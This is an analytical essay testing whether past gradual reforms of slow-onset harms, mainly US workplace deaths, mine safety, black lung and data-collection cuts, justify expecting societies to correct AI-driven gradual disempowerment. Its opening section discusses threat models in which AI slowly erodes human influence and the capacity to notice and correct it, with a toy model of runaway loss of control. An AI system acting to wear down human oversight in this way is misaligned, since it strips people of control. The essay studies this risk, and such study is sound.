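# Slow-onset harms that gradual reform corrected, and what they suggest about AI-driven disempowerment

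## The argument from past corrections and how to test it

The CDC's *Improvements in Workplace Safety* (1999) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics documented about 23,000 industrial deaths among 38 million workers in 1913, or 61 per 100,000. The Bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives 5,070 deaths for 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000. The exact ratio between these rates is unreliable because the modern census draws on more than 25,500 documents, includes homicides and drug overdoses at work, and divides by full-time-equivalent workers rather than a headcount. But most of the decline must be real, since the gap is more than eighteenfold and a separate National Safety Council series fell by 90 percent between 1933 and 1997.

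Over roughly the same century, rich countries also greatly reduced road deaths, smoking, lead from gasoline, and smoke and acid rain. They did much of this by *incremental reform*, a series of limited steps that could each be revised in light of the results. Some people now cite this record in the debate about *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They argue that because societies dealt with the earlier harms a step at a time, they would deal with this one too.

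A *slow-onset harm* is one whose total grows over years or decades, either because single events add up or because each injury takes years to appear. A *correction* is a large, lasting fall in a harm, caused at least partly by deliberate action and not just by luck or economic change.

### The argument in four steps

1. Slow-onset harms leave people time to notice them and respond.
2. Societies have repeatedly used that time to correct such harms.
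3. AI-driven disempowerment would be slow.
4. So societies would probably correct it too.

The last step is a prediction based on resemblance, so its reliability depends on how close the resemblance is. The steps also come from different writers with different targets.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning from error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means forecasting a harm and preventing it, with resilience, which means accepting some errors, learning from them and recovering in better shape. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse, which is often too much to ask. Resilience needs general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which decentralised trial and error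 builds up. Wildavsky thought history supported him because society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep arriving.

In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) accepted much of this but objected to the inference from the record. He pointed out that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that some of the monitoring that improved public health might never have happened if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wanted. This objection is serious because, if it is right, the falling death rates are partly evidence for anticipation. Wildavsky also allowed exceptions, and ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had set apart difficulties from which a society could not recover.

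The psychologist Steven Pinker reports in *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), that over the twentieth century an American's chance of dying on the job fell by 95 percent, and of dying in a car accident by 96 percent. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he applies this record to AI. He argues that governments and engineers used accident statistics as feedback, and that the resulting rules, devices and design changes made technology steadily safer. He sees AI as a technology like any other, which people develop in increments and test before they use it.

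Pinker was answering people who feared a sudden AI takeover, or a machine that pursues a badly worded goal to disaster. He was not writing about a slow loss of influence, so using his evidence against that worry extends his argument. The extension is natural, though, because his essay's underlying claim, taken from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is that a healthy society lets what its members notice feed back into how it is governed, and that such a society can use technology for human purposes. Pinker (2018) also does not treat progress as automatic, writing in *The Enlightenment Is Working* that past advances "are no guarantee that progress will continue".

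Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to applying the whole argument to AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, such as mining, meatpacking, garments and steamboats. They argue that companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear the cost of poor safety, and that "AI is no exception". They also supply the argument's third step. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The essay treats AI's slow, systemic risks as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

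It also contains a counterexample. Social media companies raced too, and regulators were slow to act, although the harms emerged gradually enough to give them plenty of time. Narayanan and Kapoor put this down partly to the harms being harder to attribute. When a car or an aircraft fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, whereas research on the harms of social media remains contested. In the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the European Environment Agency looked back on the first volume's 14 case studies of health and environmental hazards and concluded that people had often ignored clear evidence of harm. The first step of the argument is therefore true but weak, since time is necessary for a response but doesn't guarantee one.

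A newer defence of the second step comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who see what is happening, object and organise. He cites the textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12 and, more recently, strikes by screenwriters over the use of AI. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which the public does not react, but a weaker reason to expect correction, because Jedlička predicts conflict, with trends that branch, reverse or jump. He also grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

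### Three kinds of slow harm

The phrase "slow-onset harm" covers processes that work quite differently. Deaths at work and on the road are sudden and individually visible, and only the total builds slowly. When a mine roof falls or a car hits a pedestrian, everyone nearby knows what happened. People may argue for decades about who should pay and what prevention is worth, but they do not need research to learn what caused the deaths.

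With smoking and lead, the injury appears years after the exposure. A doctor cannot tell from one patient with lung cancer what caused it, so researchers have to compare large groups of exposed and unexposed people. Correction has to wait for that research, and anyone who profits from the product has an interest in disputing the findings.

Disempowerment is a loss of the ability to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI takes over human labour and thinking, it can weaken both the controls people use deliberately, such as voting and consumer choice, and the indirect influence they have because institutions need their participation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals, and warns that many small, often rational decisions to delegate could wear that capacity down.

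A society's *corrective capacity* is its ability to notice a harm and act on it. It is made up of voters, elections, courts, unions, newspapers, science and government agencies. Road deaths leave these working, whereas disempowerment would damage them.

A toy model shows what difference that could make. Let H be a harm as a share of its worst possible level, and let a steady pressure g push it upward. For an ordinary harm, suppose the response grows in proportion to the harm, with strength c:

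rate of change of H = g − cH

The harm rises until response and pressure balance, at H = g/c. With g at 0.3 and c at 1, it settles at 0.3. Now let H be the share of influence that people have lost, and suppose that only the influence they still have, 1 − H, can do any correcting:

rate of change of H = g − cH(1 − H)

Here the response peaks at c/4, when half the influence is gone. With the same numbers, the pressure is 0.3 and the response never exceeds 0.25, so the loss grows until it reaches 1. If the pressure is only 0.16, the loss settles at 0.2, much as an ordinary harm would, but a shock that pushed it past 0.8 would make it continue to 1.

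The numbers are invented, and the second equation assumes that the ability to respond shrinks in step with the loss, which a sceptic would dispute. If people mobilise early and hard, as Jedlička expects, c is large while H is still small, and disempowerment behaves much like the other harms. Much therefore depends on whether people would notice in time, and several recent papers give reasons to doubt that they would. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the decreases in human control might be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could permanently lose their influence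 while remaining numerous and prosperous, in which case the usual signs of trouble would be missing.

### How to test the argument

The test has seven steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Check the figures. A *rate* is harm divided by exposure, such as deaths per 100,000 workers or per 100 million vehicle miles. It can fall while the number of deaths rises, and a change of definition can look like progress.
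2. Reconstruct the cases: deaths at work, road deaths, smoking, leaded gasoline, and smoke and acid rain.
3. Separate reform from other causes. The CDC says that the data link falling deaths at work to specific interventions only in some instances, and that the mix of American industries changed a great deal over the period. HumanProgress, a website that documents long-run improvements, gives part of the credit to a tight labour market, which let workers move to better employers before general regulation arrived. Settling such questions takes a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the reform. The best evidence for one is often a *natural experiment*, a comparison that becomes possible because a rule or event affected some people or places and not otherwise similar ones.
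4. Count the harm done before correction came.
5. Find the conditions that made correction possible. Two candidates are an *identifiable victim*, meaning a particular person whom others know to have suffered the harm, as opposed to an expected number of unnamed people, and the absence of *concentrated opposition*, which is resistance from a few organised parties that would each lose a great deal from reform.
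6. Allow for harms that nobody corrected. A list of successes invites *survivorship bias*, the error of judging from cases that came through a selection while overlooking those that did not.
7. Compare AI-driven disempowerment with the past cases, feature by feature.

The argument could fail at several of these points. If deaths at work fell mainly because people left the mines for offices, the case is little evidence that reform works. If reform did reduce deaths, but only where victims could be identified and causes were clear, the first three steps of the argument could be true and the conclusion still would not follow.

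For each case the reader needs four dates: the first credible warning, when somebody with real evidence said that the harm was happening; accepted proof, when the main scientific or official bodies agreed on the cause; the first effective measure, meaning the first that substantially reduced the harm, which is often later than the first law; and the year in which the harm had halved from its peak. The *delay* is the number of years between the first credible warning and the first effective measure. The European Environment Agency took a similar approach in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which experts on each hazard had to date the early warnings and trace how people used or neglected them.

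The dates involve judgement. Hindsight can easily make an early warning seem more credible than it was at the time, and "accepted proof" hardly applies to a mine collapse. The dates are still useful because they show how much harm can occur even when a correction succeeds. For example, if a hypothetical harm kills 10,000 people a year, a 30-year delay before effective action means 300,000 deaths. If annual deaths then halve every 20 years, about 290,000 more people die.

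The dates also provide a standard for "slow" in the third step of the argument. A loss of human influence that took 25 years would seem slow to most people, but it would be complete before a correction with a 30-year delay began.

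## Checking the figures: how slow harms came to be counted

Nobody can say when a harm peaked, or that it has halved, unless somebody was counting. A family knows about one death and people in a town may know about ten, but whether anyone knows about thousands across a country depends on who had to report deaths, to whom, and what happened to those who failed to.

### From death registers to blood samples

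Under an Act of 1836, local registrars in England and Wales began recording deaths in July 1837, on forms with a column for the cause. William Farr, a physician who joined the General Register Office in London soon afterwards, sorted the entries into a fixed list of causes and published tables by district, age and sex. Until 1874 no doctor had to certify a cause of death, so many entries rested on what a relative told the registrar. Still, Farr's readers could see that people in some districts died at far higher rates than people elsewhere, whereas a parish clerk had seen only the burials in his own parish. Farr also matched deaths to the occupations in the 1851 census and found that middle-aged innkeepers and butchers died at much higher rates than farmers, which no doctor could have learned from his own patients.

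Farr had good tables but still drew a wrong conclusion from them. He noticed that London's cholera deaths in 1848–49 fell steadily with height above the Thames, and took this as support for the theory that bad air spread the disease. The pattern was real, but people in low-lying districts also tended to drink dirtier water. Farr accepted the water theory after he sorted the deaths in later epidemics by water company.

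The United States had nothing comparable for deaths at work. *A Century-Long Quest for Meaningful and Accurate Occupational Injury and Illness Statistics* (Drudi, 1998) reports that no state required employers to report injuries before the 1890s, and that later reporting laws were narrow and poorly enforced. Even the railways, which faced fines for not reporting, submitted figures that were not entirely reliable. In 1907 the writer Arthur Reeves proposed that states require a report of every incident and that the federal labour bureau add them up, but his proposal was not adopted.

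Private investigators did the work instead. With money from the Russell Sage Foundation, the lawyer Crystal Eastman and a small team went through the coroner's records from July 1906 to June 1907 for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. They could not compel employers to answer questions, so they relied on the coroner's legal duty to look into violent deaths, and then interviewed families and witnesses. The CDC, which calls this the earliest systematic US survey of workplace deaths in the twentieth century, gives the total as 526, or about ten a week, including 195 steelworkers. Neighbours had known about many of the deaths individually, but a complete list for the year let people ask which jobs killed most often, whose fault the deaths were, and what the families received afterwards.

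National totals of road deaths, taken from death certificates, existed long before national data on the crashes themselves. Congress gave the federal government powers over vehicle and highway safety in 1966, and in 1975 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began a census of fatal crashes. State analysts combine police reports, death certificates, and licence and registration files for every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days. The records showed which cars people died in, where they sat, whether they wore belts and whether the driver had been drinking. Researchers could compare a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car. But the census leaves out crashes that everyone survived, so on its own it cannot show how dangerous a typical crash is.

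National blood surveys shifted the count from deaths to exposure, which comes earlier. The National Center for Health Statistics runs these surveys under authority dating from the National Health Survey Act of 1956. The law doesn't require anyone to take part, so staff invite a random sample of the population and examine the volunteers in mobile clinics. They first measured lead in blood in the 1976–80 round, and the results influenced later decisions on leaded gasoline. A child with moderately raised blood lead usually has no symptoms that a parent would notice, so such cases would usually have gone uncounted without the blood test. Some researchers have proposed measures of human influence over institutions for much the same reason, to have a measurement before anyone can identify a victim. A national sample is too sparse to identify one contaminated school, so health departments also need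 local test results and somebody to collect them.

### Counts and rates

Death counts and death rates can move very differently. The CDC reports that average annual deaths in American mining fell from 3,329 in 1911–15 to 89 in 1996–97, a 37-fold drop. The death rate fell about 13-fold, from 329 to 25 per 100,000 miners. The rest of the drop in deaths came from the workforce shrinking from about 1 million to 356,000, so the 37-fold figure overstates how much safer mining became.

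For the whole economy, raw counts understate the improvement instead. The National Safety Council's death rate fell by 90 percent, but annual deaths fell by only 65 percent, from 14,500 to 5,100, because the workforce more than tripled. Raw counts are especially hard to interpret for steel. The 195 steelworkers who died in Allegheny County far outnumber the 17 who died in the entire country in 1997, but without the number of steelworkers at each date, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to safer mills.

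The trend also depends on whether deaths are counted per mile or per resident. When people drive more each year, deaths per mile fall faster than deaths per resident. Deaths per mile measure how safe driving is, while deaths per resident measure how much harm cars do to a population.

### A misleading join

Before 1992, American statisticians could not agree on how many people died at work. Drudi lists three official or semi-official figures for 1990: 2,900, 5,500 and 10,500.

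The lowest figure came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. Fatal injuries are so rare among all injuries that a sample survey measures them badly. The middle figure came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the CDC's research institute for workplace hazards, which counted death certificates with the "at work" box ticked. Whoever filled in the certificate might not think of a car crash as a work death, and the 1990 figure also lacked Connecticut and New York City. The National Safety Council's estimate, which drew on many sources, was the highest even though it excluded homicides and suicides.

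In 1992 the Bureau stopped sampling and began a census of fatal injuries, which is the source of the current figures. Its staff check up to 25 kinds of document for each death, so they can learn from a news report what a death certificate left out. They found 6,217 deaths in the first year, which suggests that NIOSH's figure had been somewhat low and the Council's much too high. The Council then adopted the Bureau's count, excluding homicides and suicides.

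The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* takes its figures up to 1990 from the Council and those from 1995 onwards from the census, so a chart of the whole period combines two sources. The table lists these figures beside the NIOSH series, which used one method throughout.

| Deaths per 100,000 workers | National Safety Council | NIOSH | Census of fatal injuries |
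|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 18.0 | | |
| 1980 | 13.0 | 7.5 | |
| 1990 | 9.0 | | |
| 1995 | | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 2013 | | | 3.3 |

On the chart, the rate drops from 13.0 in 1980 to 4.9 in 1995, or by 62 percent. In the NIOSH series, it drops from 7.5 to 4.3 over the same period, or by 43 percent. The chart is most misleading between 1990 and 1995, when its rate falls by 46 percent. At the average pace of the NIOSH series, the rate would fall by about 17 percent in five years, so most of the apparent drop comes from the change of source.

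Comparing years only within each series and then multiplying the ratios fixes this. From 1970 to 1980 the Council's rate fell to 0.72 of its starting level, from 1980 to 1995 the NIOSH rate fell to 0.57, and from 1995 to 2013 the census rate fell to 0.67. The product is 0.28, a fall of 72 percent, compared with 82 percent in the chart. This method assumes that each source missed or overcounted a roughly constant share of deaths, which is a much weaker assumption than that all three were right.

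The same break affects the Council's figures, which show a 90 percent decline since 1933, so that series is less independent of the modern census than it looks. The Council's rate for 1990 was about 1.7 times the census rate for 1992. If the Council overstated the 1933 rate by the same factor, the true rate that year was closer to 21 per 100,000 than to 37, and the fall to 4 by 1997 was about 80 percent. Nobody knows whether the overstatement was that large in 1933, but even with this correction, the decline is much too big for a change of method to explain.

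### What injury counts leave out

The census covers injuries, so it leaves out the shipyard worker who dies of an asbestos cancer forty years after exposure and the miner who dies of lung disease in retirement. Their deaths appear in the general mortality figures, usually with nothing to connect them to a job.

Researchers have to estimate these deaths. If a share *p* of the population has had an exposure that multiplies the risk of a disease by *R*, the fraction of cases due to the exposure is

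p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

If 10 percent of people are exposed and exposure doubles their risk, it accounts for 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent, of all deaths from the disease, although no one can say which ones. Adding up calculations of this kind, the epidemiologist Kyle Steenland and colleagues estimated in 2003 that occupational disease killed about 49,000 Americans in 1997, with a range from 26,000 to 72,000. Injuries killed about 6,200. On those figures, injuries, which are the best-counted deaths, made up roughly one in nine of the total. The famous decline is in fatal injuries, so it does not show that work as a whole became safer by the same proportion.

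Counts of illness are also harder to compare over time. Reported disorders from repeated trauma, such as strain injuries to the wrist, increased elevenfold between 1982 and 1994, probably in part because doctors and employers learned to recognise and record them.

Employers can influence the count as well. Under a standard the Bureau adopted in 1937, a firm did not have to record an injury if it moved the worker to an easier job, because the worker was counted as having lost no time. Reporting was also voluntary, and the firms with the worst records were the least likely to report. Drudi notes that fewer than a third of the construction firms in the Bureau's 1948–49 sample supplied usable figures on deaths. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 made record-keeping and reporting compulsory and required firms to record injuries that led to a transfer.

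### When the counting stops

People can cite success in reducing a harm as a reason to count it less. In 1926 Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut told a Senate hearing that because his state's compensation law had led manufacturers to look after safety themselves, "we do not find it necessary to collect accident statistics any more".

On 1 April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, sent layoff notices to thousands of staff. The cuts affected federal work on smoking, childhood lead exposure and workplace injuries, and by late 2026 the three had fared quite differently.

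Monitoring of work injuries fared best. The layoff notices went to 90 percent of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, but HHS revoked all of them in January 2026, according to *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026) by AIHA, an association of workplace-health professionals. The reversal followed lawsuits and objections from unions and some members of Congress, and AIHA's campaigns had generated more than 9,900 letters. The Department of Labor, not HHS, runs the census of fatal injuries, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics published the 2024 figures as usual.

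The CDC's childhood lead branch lost its staff just as officials in Milwaukee were asking for help with lead in the city's schools. Another year of national data on children's blood lead was almost ready for publication, according to an official cited in CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s cuts to CDC lead poisoning team*. By August 2026 the department had reinstated some staff who support lead-poisoning control, according to ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026). That is good news, but not a full restoration, because returning staff still have to rebuild the flow of data from the states.

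The National Youth Tobacco Survey continued after the administration closed the office that had helped run it, the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health. Fieldworkers had been questioning students since 6 January 2025 and finished on 4 April, three days after the layoff notices. The administration later moved the survey to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which released the raw data in March 2026 without any analysis, as Glantz (2026) complained in *FDA releases 2025 NYTS data without any analysis*. The first summaries came from a tobacco company, Altria, and from researchers at Rutgers University. The FDA has since reported, in *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, that 1.4 percent of middle and high school students were current cigarette smokers in 2025. It also said that it was collecting the 2026 data and described plans for 2027–29.

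The 2025 figures are based on responses from roughly 30 percent of the intended sample. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) reports that only 36 percent of the schools in the sample took part, and that about 83 percent of students in those schools responded. Weighting can correct for known differences between schools, but if the schools that declined had more smokers for reasons nobody recorded, the estimate is too low.

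The smoking office was still idle in October 2026. Congress had given it $246 million, but its permanent staff were on paid leave and barred from working, according to union figures in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The union counted about 50 CDC programmes with money and little or no staff. A federal court had blocked the layoffs in July 2025, according to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*, but the ruling kept people on the payroll without putting them back to work. The office had coordinated a survey of young people's tobacco use in other countries, and The Examination's *Trump’s cuts jeopardize crucial tobacco trends data in the US and beyond* warned that some of the world's poorest would lose information they rely on.

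So courts, unions and Congress repaired part of the damage within a year or two. A gap in the data is harder to repair, because nobody can go back to 2025 and test a child's blood.

### Whether the EPA still values lives saved by cleaner air

Counting deaths from air pollution takes an extra step, because a death certificate may list a heart attack but not the polluted air that contributed to it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has therefore used models to estimate how many tons of pollution a rule would prevent, how much cleaner the air would be, and how many fewer people would die. Its analysts then multiply the number of deaths prevented by a dollar value per death, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

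In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). EPA (2026), the economic analysis for new limits on gas turbines, estimates that the limits would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by between 15 and 296 tons a year by 2032 and cost industry about $22.6 million a year. It gives no dollar figure for the health benefits. In a sentence quoted by Health Policy Watch, the agency states that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone".

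A month later the agency repealed amendments to its limits on toxic emissions from coal and oil power plants. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) lists heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the known effects of breathing particles. But Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency "did not quantify or monetize" any of these effects.

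The EPA's 2026 rules put no money value on the health benefits of reducing these two pollutants. The agency says its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", and that it will resume valuing these benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards. A spokesperson told Axios that leaving out a money value is not the same as ignoring health (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that the agency is attacking peer-reviewed methods it has used for decades.

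When an estimate is uncertain, as this one is, the usual way to avoid false precision is to give a wider range. If the estimate is left blank beside a cost of $22.6 million, anyone weighing the rule has a figure for only one side. No register lists the people killed by fine particles, so without an estimate, nobody has counted them.

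## Deaths at work: making employers pay for accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stop neglecting safety once they have to bear the cost, and mining is one of their examples. The history of workplace deaths in America supports their argument fairly well for accidents, but much less well for lung disease, which takes decades to appear.

### Why accidents were cheap

Around 1900, an injured American worker, or the family of one who had died, had to sue the employer and prove negligence to get compensation. The employer could reply that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, that another employee had caused the accident, or that the worker was partly at fault. Suppose a brakeman was hurt while coupling two freight cars because the driver backed the engine too early. The railway could argue that every brakeman knew coupling was dangerous, that the driver, not the company,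 was to blame, and that the brakeman should have waited for a signal. Any one of these defences would usually defeat the claim.

Mark Aldrich (2001), in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, cites surveys from about 1900 in which only about half the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation. The average payment was about half a year's pay. Employers therefore had little financial reason to give up dangerous methods.

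American coal mines were more dangerous than British ones, and the gap was growing. American soft-coal miners died at a rate of 2.52 per thousand a year in 1890–94, compared with 1.61 in Britain. By 1900–04 the American rate had risen to 3.53 and the British rate had fallen to 1.28. Part of the gap came from geology. American coal lay near the surface, and miners dug it cheaply from separate rooms, which took a lot of blasting and made supervision difficult. But geology does not easily explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. The law may explain some of that divergence, since Parliament entitled workers in British mines, railways and factories to compensation without proof of fault in 1897, thirteen years before New York tried to do the same.

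### Couplers and brakes

On the American railways, a count of accidents led fairly directly to an effective law. Brakemen on freight trains had to go between moving cars to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes. In 1889 American trainmen died at a rate of 8.52 per thousand, exactly twice the British rate.

During the 1880s a small group of regulators, workers and managers campaigned for safer equipment. By the end of the decade railways could buy an air brake that worked on long freight trains and a coupler that locked automatically. In 1889–90 the new Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident statistics, which showed how many men were dying while coupling and braking cars. Congress responded with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which made the new equipment compulsory. Aldrich calls it the first federal law intended mainly to make work safer.

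Between about 1889 and 1901, trainmen's deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand. Deaths from falling off cars or hitting overhead structures fell from 3.25 to 2.03. But the total death rate fell only from 8.52 to 7.35, so deaths from other causes, such as collisions, must have risen by about 1 per thousand. The Act reduced the dangers it covered, but railway work remained very dangerous.

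The railways also had a commercial reason to comply, because the new equipment made freight trains more productive. Companies had started fitting it after 1888, before the law required it. The trainmen's unions won many more equipment rules after 1900, but these dealt with smaller risks and had little combined effect.

### Raising the price of a death

In 1908 Congress sharply limited the defences that railways could use when a worker in interstate commerce was hurt. A death that had cost a railway perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. Two years later New York passed the first state workers' compensation law, under which employers paid a fixed amount for each injury and nobody had to prove fault. The state's highest court struck down the compulsory scheme in 1911, and New York had to amend its constitution to bring it back. Still, forty-four states passed compensation laws between 1911 and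 1921.

Many businesses liked compensation because it made their costs predictable and reduced conflict with workers. Unions wanted larger and more certain payments. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, had also studied the German system and thought it made employers take more interest in safety.

At the 1901 death rate of 2.5 per thousand, a railway with 10,000 workers lost 25 of them a year. Those deaths cost the company $5,000 at $200 each under the old law, and $50,000 at $2,000 each under the new one. Suppose a safety engineer and his staff cost $8,000 a year and could prevent one death in five. Hiring them would have saved the company $1,000 a year in payments to families under the old law and $10,000 under the new one. Under the new law, the department would have paid for itself even without counting nonfatal injuries.

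Large firms reacted much as this predicts. They put guards on machines and power sources, and machine makers started to sell safer designs. Managers looked for hidden dangers, made workers wear hard hats and safety glasses, and set up safety departments run by engineers, along with committees that included workers. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they had learned. In steelmaking, the death rate fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, and the injury rate fell from 44.1 to 11.7.

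Aldrich thinks the rise in accident costs started the long decline, but he also credits lower job turnover, which meant fewer inexperienced workers, and electric power, which replaced some of the dangerous machinery that had carried power around factories. Small firms, which paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, reduced their risks less than large firms did. This is the best sign that cost mattered, though small firms could also less easily afford an engineer, which may explain part of the difference.

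### Mine disasters and federal inspectors

Underground coal mines became safer only slowly, because safety was expensive there and many owners saw little return on it. Reform tended to follow disasters. On 6 December 1907, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys, though unofficial estimates exceeded 500. In 1910 Congress set up the Bureau of Mines to study how to prevent such explosions.

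Explosions caused a minority of miners' deaths. The CDC reports that they killed 911 of the 2,534 men who died in soft-coal mines in 1907, or 36 percent, and that collapsing roofs and walls have killed more miners over the years. But 869 of the 2,534 died in 11 incidents, and a roof fall that killed one man would not have led to the creation of a federal bureau.

The Bureau had no power to regulate, but it could do research, and mines adopted explosives that would not ignite methane, better ventilation, and a layer of powdered rock over the coal dust to stop it from catching fire. Deaths from explosions fell from an average of 477 a year in 1906–10 to fewer than 3 a year in 1991–95. Federal inspection began only in 1941, after six explosions killed 276 men in 1940.

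Two events led to a much stronger law. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968, and a few months later miners in the state went on strike over black lung, the disease caused by coal-mine dust. *A Scourge Returns*, a history of the disease, credits the strike with getting Congress to pass the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. According to the same history, the Act required four inspections a year in every underground mine, limited the dust that miners could breathe, and set up compensation for disabled miners and a voluntary X-ray programme. The death rate from coal-mining injuries fell by about half between 1966–70 and 1971–75.

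The 1969 act became the model for the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covered most other workplaces. Manufacturing injuries had risen from 12.0 to 15.2 per million hours during the 1960s boom, and unions had become much more powerful since the war. The 1970 act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards and inspects workplaces, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research. A separate mine agency followed in 1973 and later became the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The effects of the 1970 act itself are harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from a study of randomly assigned inspections.

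### Deaths at work now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics census counted 5,070 deaths in 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000 workers. The rate was the same in 2013, so the long decline seems to have stalled.

The remaining deaths differ from those that machine guards and safety engineers were meant to prevent. In 2024, running machinery struck, caught or crushed 213 people and fires and explosions killed 93, while transport incidents killed 1,937. Another 470 workers died by homicide and 410 from overdoses. Of all the workers who died, 888 were self-employed and had no employer who could be made to pay.

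Other rich countries have gone further. Britain's Health and Safety Executive counted 124 worker deaths in 2024–25, or about 0.4 per 100,000, excluding most road crashes. Without all transport deaths, violence and overdoses, the American count is about 1,990, or 1.3 per 100,000, still more than three times the British rate.

Poorer countries appear to have much higher rates of fatal accidents at work. Jukka Takala of the International Labour Organization estimated in 1999 that about 14 of every 100,000 workers worldwide died in them each year, with roughly 5 in rich market economies and more than 20 in sub-Saharan Africa. Many governments had no usable count, so he filled the gaps with rates from countries that did.

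Official figures can also overstate a decline. *Occupational accidents in Russia and the Russian Arctic* (Dudarev, Karnachev and Odland, 2013) reports that Russia's recorded accident rate fell about fivefold between 1975 and 2010 while its workplace death rate only halved, even though more people were working in hazardous conditions. Employers can hide a broken arm more easily than a death, so underreporting probably explains part of the difference.

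### The return of black lung

Black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, is a gradual scarring of the lungs. It has no cure and can progress after a miner stops being exposed to coal dust. Since 1970 NIOSH has offered working miners free chest X-rays, normally about every five years, and at least two certified readers must agree on each result.

Coal workers' pneumoconiosis became much less common in the decades after the 1969 act, but the trend later reversed. *Continued Increase in Prevalence of Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis in the United States* (Blackley, Halldin and Laney, 2018) reports that prevalence among underground miners with at least 25 years' service fell from more than 30 percent in the mid-1970s to about 5 percent in the late 1990s. By 2017 it was above 10 percent nationally and 20.6 percent in central Appalachia (Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia).

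The rate of black lung has since risen. Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026) reports that NIOSH's latest figure for long-serving miners in central Appalachia is 32.5 percent, the highest since 1978 and up from a low of 7 percent in 1999. The new figure is based on 91 cases among 280 miners, so chance alone could move it by five or six points either way, but even 27 percent would be well above the 2017 figure. Screening is also voluntary, and in recent decades only 30 to 40 percent of miners have taken part in a given year. Blackley and colleagues cite an earlier check which found that voluntary participation had not produced the trend, and that the X-rays probably understate the disease.

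The rock had changed, though the dust limits had not been relaxed. Companies had mined out the thick Appalachian seams and moved to thinner ones, where machines cut through a lot of stone containing silica, which is far more toxic than coal dust. *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners* (Myers, Blackley and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,319 miners X-rayed between 1991 and 2024. Among those who had operated the machines that cut the coal, 14.3 percent had black lung in central Appalachia and 2.3 percent elsewhere. Among labourers, the rates were 7.0 and 1.6 percent. Appalachian miners had also worked underground for longer, but even after adjustment for that, they were nearly four times as likely to have the disease.

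NIOSH recommended a tighter silica limit for coal mines in 1974, and MSHA adopted one in 2024, halving the permitted level to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Mining companies accepted the new limit but sued over how MSHA would enforce it. MSHA confirms that a court order has put enforcement on hold.

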